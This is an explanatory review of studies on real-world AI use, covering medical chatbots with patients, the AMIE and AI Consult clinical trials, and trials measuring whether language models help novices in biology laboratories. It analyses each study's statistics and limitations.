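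The second test used simulated users. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models before answering the same two questions. They ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, and both scores were well above those of the real users. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time on average, so the simulation showed hardly any of the drop that occurred with real users.

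The simulated users also behaved far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right care or none did. Real people given the same scenario differed in what they typed and what they chose.

These simulated users overestimated success and gave only a weak indication of which scenarios were hard for real users. When they scored 10 points higher at choosing care on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o scored about 3 points higher on average. The relationship was no stronger for the other two models, and there was none for naming conditions.

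This is strong evidence against relying on this simulation to judge safety. The simulation used one model and one short prompt, although the prompt was based on one from earlier research on simulated patients. A simulation built from transcripts of real conversations might copy people's omissions more accurately, but developers would need results from real users to check it. Even crude simulated users can help a developer find faults before involving people. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a cooperative simulated patient who reports every symptom, there is little need to test it on less cooperative patients.

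### What may have changed since 2024

The participants were not ill. They read about an illness and received £2.25 regardless of their answers. Someone in severe pain would probably try harder and would not need to look up where it hurt. But fear and pain can also make people worse at explaining themselves, so real patients might do better or worse than the participants. The scenarios covered common conditions, and chatbots may be more useful when an illness is rare and harder to find through a web search.

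The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. Better medical knowledge alone could do little to improve the first result, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. Newer chatbots would have to ask better questions and make their main recommendation clearer. Better judgement could also improve the choice of care, which the old models got wrong in more than 40% of cases.

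It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tan and colleagues ran a trial of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with American adults preparing for real medical appointments. One group used a chatbot that Google had instructed to ask about their situation, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. The control group used the same model with only minimal instructions. In surveys after the conversation, 73.8% of the first group and 57.0% of the control group felt prepared for the visit. Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of those from the first group and 50.6% of those from the control group.

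These results suggest that instructing a chatbot to ask questions makes it more useful, but they don't show whether people made better decisions. Every participant had an AI system, so the trial could not compare a chatbot with a web search. Google randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had conversations that the researchers could analyse, and the surveys covered 460 conversations.

The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own. In Bean's study too, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they were no better at choosing care and worse at naming the condition. Users' satisfaction therefore seems a poor substitute for checking whether they made the right decision.

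### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases and reported in *Nature Medicine* that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenged this figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

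The original test had 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to an emergency department now). The chatbot also had to rely only on the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

D was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 cases. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each illness, one case included measurements and the other gave only symptoms. The 16 versions of each case produced 64 answers in total, and 33 of them recommended care that wasn't urgent enough, which gives the 51.6%. Of those 33, 28 were about asthma. The figure therefore covers only two illnesses and doesn't measure the share of all emergencies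 that the chatbot would miss. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro's team disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Right on all 60 cases |
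|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style rules | Letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original, without the rules | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The researchers argued in an earlier version of their reply that the exam format was causing the failures and that natural messages would largely fix them. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. The original study's cases gave the opposite result, with more under-triage in free text, and the researchers withdrew their general claim. The later results support the narrower conclusion that the format can greatly change the measured error rate in either direction.

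Part of the difference comes from turning a written answer into a letter grade. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, to see a doctor that day, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or if they couldn't check. Two language models then graded the main recommendation, often as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and counts as under-triage. None of the free-text answers on the four emergency cases received a grade lower than C.

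Such an answer is good advice for a patient who checks at once and goes to hospital, but a patient who puts off the check could die. Bean's participants often failed to use a correct suggestion from the chatbot, so patients may not carry out a conditional plan. Neither side of this dispute can settle whether the answer is dangerous, because neither tested the chatbots with patients or with anyone playing a patient.

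The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work. Using the original study's published data, they looked at the versions of the four emergency cases that they had given to the other models, and found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of one case. They recommend a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receives answers written in advance. This would measure how well a chatbot gathers information, but a further study with people would be needed to find out whether they follow its advice.

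### AMIE, from patient actors to a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. Its developers refined it partly through conversations with simulated patients, then tested it with actors trained to play particular patients. AMIE equalled or outperformed primary care doctors at diagnosis, but the doctors had to work by text chat, which is not how they normally see patients.

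*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the next step, a test with patients at a Boston clinic. From April to November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 attended the appointment. The clinic sent the doctor the transcript and a summary with possible diagnoses. Another doctor watched each chat live through screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient became distressed, asked to end it or seemed at risk of harm.

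The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke to the patient three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek urgent help, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

If 3% of chats needed stopping, the chance of 100 chats passing without a stop would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no stops in 100 chats is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 3% of such chats would need stopping. If a million people each had one chat, 3% would be 30,000 chats.

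The patients also faced less risk than the general public would. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. We therefore can't learn from the study whether AMIE would send someone with a dangerous illness to hospital, which is the question in the ChatGPT Health dispute. Participants also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

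AMIE's first suggestion matched the patient's final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list of up to seven included that diagnosis in 90%. A panel of doctors established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of doctors who may have read AMIE's suggestions. As with the sepsis alarms, AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses that researchers used to score it.

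Reviewers who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE and the clinic's doctors about equally on diagnosis and on the safety of treatment plans, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. This comparison is useful but does not replace a control group. The doctors could examine patients and read their records, and many had seen AMIE's suggestions, so we don't know how well they would have done without AMIE.

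Doctors said that AMIE had helped them prepare for 33 of the 44 visits for which they answered the survey and had read its output. But the study had no control group, so it could not rule out that a paper questionnaire would have helped as much. Schaekermann (2026), a Google researcher, announced the study's publication under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. For the same reason, the study could not show such an improvement.

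Such a study can still show whether patients are willing and able to use a system. Here, about 7% of the patients who began could not finish because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's procedures. Such a study can also test how well a simulation represents real patients. The patients in Boston rated AMIE's conversations lower than the actors had, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential.

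Google is now preparing stronger evidence. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in February 2026. The trial will compare the AI with standard practice for patients who see a doctor online. Google has since said that the study is under way, but no results appear to be out yet. The developers have also added video to AMIE, so it can watch and listen to patients and guide them through a physical examination. Google tested that version on patient actors, so even a good result from the trial might not apply to the newest system.

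## An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenyan primary care

AI Consult, a tool used at a chain of Kenyan clinics, works from a clinician's notes, whereas chatbots for patients depend on an untrained person's account of the problem. It shows its advice only to the clinician. The evidence on AI Consult comes from benchmark scores for the underlying language models, a study of errors in clinicians' notes, and a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks.

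Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most patients. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that the team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model's instructions include a summary of local treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate problem, which the clinician can read about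 or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back.

### Benchmark scores and an early safety review

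OpenAI measures its models' medical ability with HealthBench, a benchmark of realistic health conversations that it built with more than 250 doctors. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that o3 scored twice as high as the earlier GPT-4o. On a harder version of the test, GPT-4o scored 0%, while newer models had reached 40% by early 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*.

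These scores help a developer choose between models, but they don't measure how fast a model responds or whether a busy clinician will act on an alert. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is of little use once the clinician has moved on.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from mid-2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers judged 115 recommendations (7.8%) actively harmful, and 67 of those ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits.

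Penda's own team had audited 99 of the earlier version's outputs and found none harmful. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. So the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, unless the tool had changed between the reviews.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom's team, from Penda and OpenAI, compared the two groups' visits. They reported a total of 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

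OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool. They read the recorded history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and scored each on a five-point scale, with the two lowest scores counting as errors. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

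These are process measures. The raters never met the patients or learned what happened to them. A clinician who examined a child's chest but didn't write it down would look careless to them, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. So some of the improvement is probably better record-keeping. But the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes alone are less likely to explain.

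Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt the result. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed a larger effect of 22% fewer treatment errors. Those ratings may have been biased towards notes that clinicians had revised after feedback from a closely related model.

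Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need, so a patient who doesn't seek further care has not necessarily had good care.

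The host of The Cognitive Revolution nevertheless told listeners that the study had shown better patient outcomes. In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu (2026) warned against "premature celebration" of findings like these.

### How much depended on coaching

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same for their colleagues, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach the others, tracked how each clinician responded to alerts, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. Most of the reductions in errors were larger in this period:

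| Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | First month | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The coaching probably helped, but the intervals overlap, and Penda also made the software faster and rewrote some of its instructions during the first month. Only clinicians with AI Consult received the coaching, which included advice to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

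### Why the trial randomised clinicians

A separate trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

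If the researchers had randomised patients, the same officer would have seen alerts for some patients but not others, and could have applied lessons from the alerts to both groups, as Dane County's commissioners may have done with the risk score. The first study suggests officers would have done this. Among clinicians who used the tool, the share of visits in which its first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, so they were avoiding some mistakes before any alert appeared.

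A trial that assigns whole groups of patients together is called cluster-randomised. Here, each cluster was the patients of one officer. Patients who see the same officer tend to have more similar results than patients who see different ones, so each extra patient in a cluster adds less information. Researchers allow for this with

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients) to 1 (identical). The trial's planners assumed about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies that ρ is only about 0.006. Even so, the 9,347 patients in the main analysis provide about as much information as 6,200 independent ones.

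Randomising officers did not completely separate the groups. Officers in the same clinic could still learn from each other, and some in the control group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study. Either would make the groups more alike and could hide part of any benefit.

### Why the adjusted result favours the tool

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

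Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were slightly higher with AI, with a raw odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The two groups had attended different clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Another, Pipeline, treated 2% and 13%. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

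| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic where failures are more common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

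The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it depends more on the statistical model than it would if the groups were balanced. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group, so it can contribute little to a comparison within clinics. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

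The interval runs from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They conclude that any benefit is "probably modest". That is a fair description of the number of patients helped, but preventing nearly half of all failures, as the favourable end of the interval implies, would be a large effect. The language model cost about four cents per patient, so under the best estimate each failure avoided would cost about $8 in model fees.

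In the AI group, 14 patients went into hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control group. The reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, but the numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better notes, unchanged prescribing

The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Visits with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

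Prescribing did not clearly change. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment. Correct treatment could mean no antibiotic. This comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a substantial improvement or harm. Use of malaria drugs was similar in the two groups. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, possibly because officers chose cheaper ones.

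The panel then examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's choice to follow or disregard the advice was unjustified.

### Possible reasons for the result

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. He told Michigan Public that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

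The first study's results lead to a similar figure. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. With the same design effect, a trial would need nearly 130,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that drop. The actual trial was designed to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. A 13% fall is well within its confidence interval, so the two studies are compatible, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) contrasts them.

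Many patients also had illnesses that clear up without treatment. In the first study, raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, while only about 4% of patients reached by phone still felt unwell after eight days. Most of those errors therefore did no harm that patients noticed within a week, so preventing them could not have changed short-term outcomes much.

Two weeks may be too short to detect some benefits. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Missing that defect might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days. But for high blood pressure, the trial also measured whether officers diagnosed the condition and started treatment. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group, and officers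 with AI were no more likely to start treatment. Longer follow-up would probably not have shown a benefit for that condition.

There is stronger evidence that officers' failure to act on alerts limited the tool's effect. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the first study's results improved after Penda began coaching. During that study, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult issued red alerts recommending oxygen, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician saw them. Randomly assigning some officers to coaching as well as alerts would show how much the failure to act on alerts matters.

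A newer model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, and the review of red alerts can't show how many those were. Njeri found the advice helpful only about half the time, so it could also be improved. But better advice in every red alert would still have little effect if officers did not act on it. In July 2025, before the trial's results came out, OpenAI argued that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor" and that the main challenge was getting clinicians to use these tools well. The panel's findings support this for red alerts.

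The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's writing instead of what the officer did. Agweyu and colleagues take the higher ratings as strong evidence of better care. The largely unchanged prescribing and blood pressure results give some reason to doubt this, though the first study's raters found fewer wrong prescriptions. Checking what the pharmacy dispensed and which tests the laboratory ran in a larger sample of visits would better show whether care changed.

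## Language models and beginners in a biology laboratory

AI Consult advised trained clinicians on work they already did every day. AI companies and governments also test whether language models could help untrained people do work they could not otherwise do, and these organizations worry most about dangerous biology. Many laboratory skills are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for medicine or weapons. Making a dangerous virus has so far required expertise that few people have, and a model that supplied it could enable more people to make one.

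Researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Measuring it takes volunteers and months of work, so developers relied heavily on written biology benchmarks instead. This was reasonable while models scored badly, because a model that can't answer questions experts can answer is unlikely to turn a beginner into an expert. A low score therefore gave developers some grounds for releasing the model.

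In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. An essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that tests like this could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous. High scores did not establish that they were, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying one out. The essay concludes that developers now also need to run regular experiments with people.

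### Beginners answering written questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Participants in the AI condition could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while those in the other condition could only search the web. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer computing task in one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

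After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. At 5%, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives a probability of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with the models. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, entirely above 1, so the models clearly helped on these questions.

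On the virology test that o3 had done well on, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On one benchmark, beginners did slightly worse with models (53.4% against 58.2%). Everyone doing that task had received the published paper containing the key information, so a model could not help by finding it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result harder to interpret.

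The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, beginners who could consult models scored 25.3%, and experts scored 32.5%. Comparing beginners with the best model is a little harsh, since they can't know in advance which model is best. But participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some probably rejected good answers. In the medical chatbot study, much of the models' knowledge was also lost in conversations with users.

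Beginners did beat the best model on one test, a broad set of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found those questions online, so this is weak evidence that people added anything.

Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they scored about 45% on average with models and 35% without. A confident mistake at the start of a laboratory project may lead someone to spend weeks on a plan that can't work, whereas in an exam it would lose them one mark.

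### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site tested beginners in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

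Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

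The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so and five without:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise in measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

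### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished, and if two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

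The researchers assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample large enough to detect that gap. Far fewer finished, so a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial is more conclusive about how many additional people succeeded. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 by a standard approximation. That interval excludes the gain of more than 20 points that the planners had assumed, but not a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which could matter a great deal to a government worried about how many people have these skills.

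Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates the effect on each task partly from the others and accounts for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

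This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for success at one to help predict success at another. The estimate is for one typical task, so it doesn't mean that 1.42 times as many beginners would complete a whole project. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

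Other results also suggested that the models gave partial help. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached a given step was larger in the model group for 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports this for 16 of 17 steps. Both counts overstate the evidence, because the same people appear at every step, and someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. When the researchers analysed each person's overall progress, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

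The clearest gain was in growing cells. The 14-point difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was 17 points and was significant. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. That figure is not independent evidence, because the method counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period.

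### Faulty plans and physical skill

The trial only partly supports the idea that the models had enough information and the beginners failed because they lacked practical skill. People who doubt that models make biology much more dangerous often point to this kind of tacit knowledge, which comes from doing a thing and is hard to put into words.

Most participants managed to grow cells, and this was the core task where models seemed to help most. The planners had expected it to be especially hard for beginners, because people traditionally learn it by working beside someone experienced. The model group did no better overall at assembling DNA, even though that task had a planning stage done entirely on a computer, which ought to suit a language model.

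In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what went wrong in the DNA task. Their team came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND. Participants first had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but some of them had ordered a mix of right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones.

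The new count divides the 77 people in the model group as follows:

| How far they got in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never ordered materials | 17 |
| Made their last attempt with a plan that could not work | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who ordered materials, 31 had a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more people would have succeeded, roughly doubling the total. This estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also work more carefully.

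These counts suggest that poor planning held back more people than poor physical skill did in this task, although a success rate of 41% means there were also many failures at the bench. They don't show how many of the faulty plans came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, especially when the questions were poorly written, but did not publish a matching count for people without models. In the original analysis, the model group ordered materials sooner but was right about as often as the internet group.

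Some of the gap also comes from how people used the models. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment can be easier to produce than an accurate description. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but heavy use may still have helped, since those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

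Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Of the others, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

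| Median prediction for completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, though 17 people is a small sample. The forecasters as a whole expected models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which the trial rules out. They also expected models to multiply the rate by about 2.25, which is still within the trial's wide interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against their forecast of how many beginners would succeed than against their belief that models could double the number.

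The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

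A small change was appropriate for such an uncertain result. Even a precise result would cover only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm and what other obstacles they face. The forecasters thought a larger effect would matter. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

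### Four new models during one trial

Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR essay, by a co-author of the Active Site trial, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants in its last weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models participants had mostly used were no longer the best available.

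Cost is a weaker objection. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that the virology benchmark cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheaper to rerun, but one meant to show that models are still worse than experts loses most of its value once models overtake the experts, which has often happened within months. The trial's scarcest resource was staff, since four people worked on it for more than a year.

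METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean. Developers would continue to run benchmarks on every release. If a trial found a danger, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers. But a company can't take back copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, so the evidence for those models has to come before release.

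### Difficulties that practitioners report

For Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies described the problems they had met. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial, which had to deal with most of these problems:

| Difficulty | In the Active Site trial | Remedies that practitioners suggest |
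|---|---|---|
| The models change during the study | Two new models arrived in the last weeks | Developers keep fixed versions available to researchers |
| The control group uses AI anyway | The researchers blocked AI sites, but 4 of 76 people admitted occasional use | Monitoring, and an amnesty for people who own up afterwards |
| People differ in their skill with AI | Everyone had four hours of training beforehand | Measuring this skill and allowing for it in the analysis |
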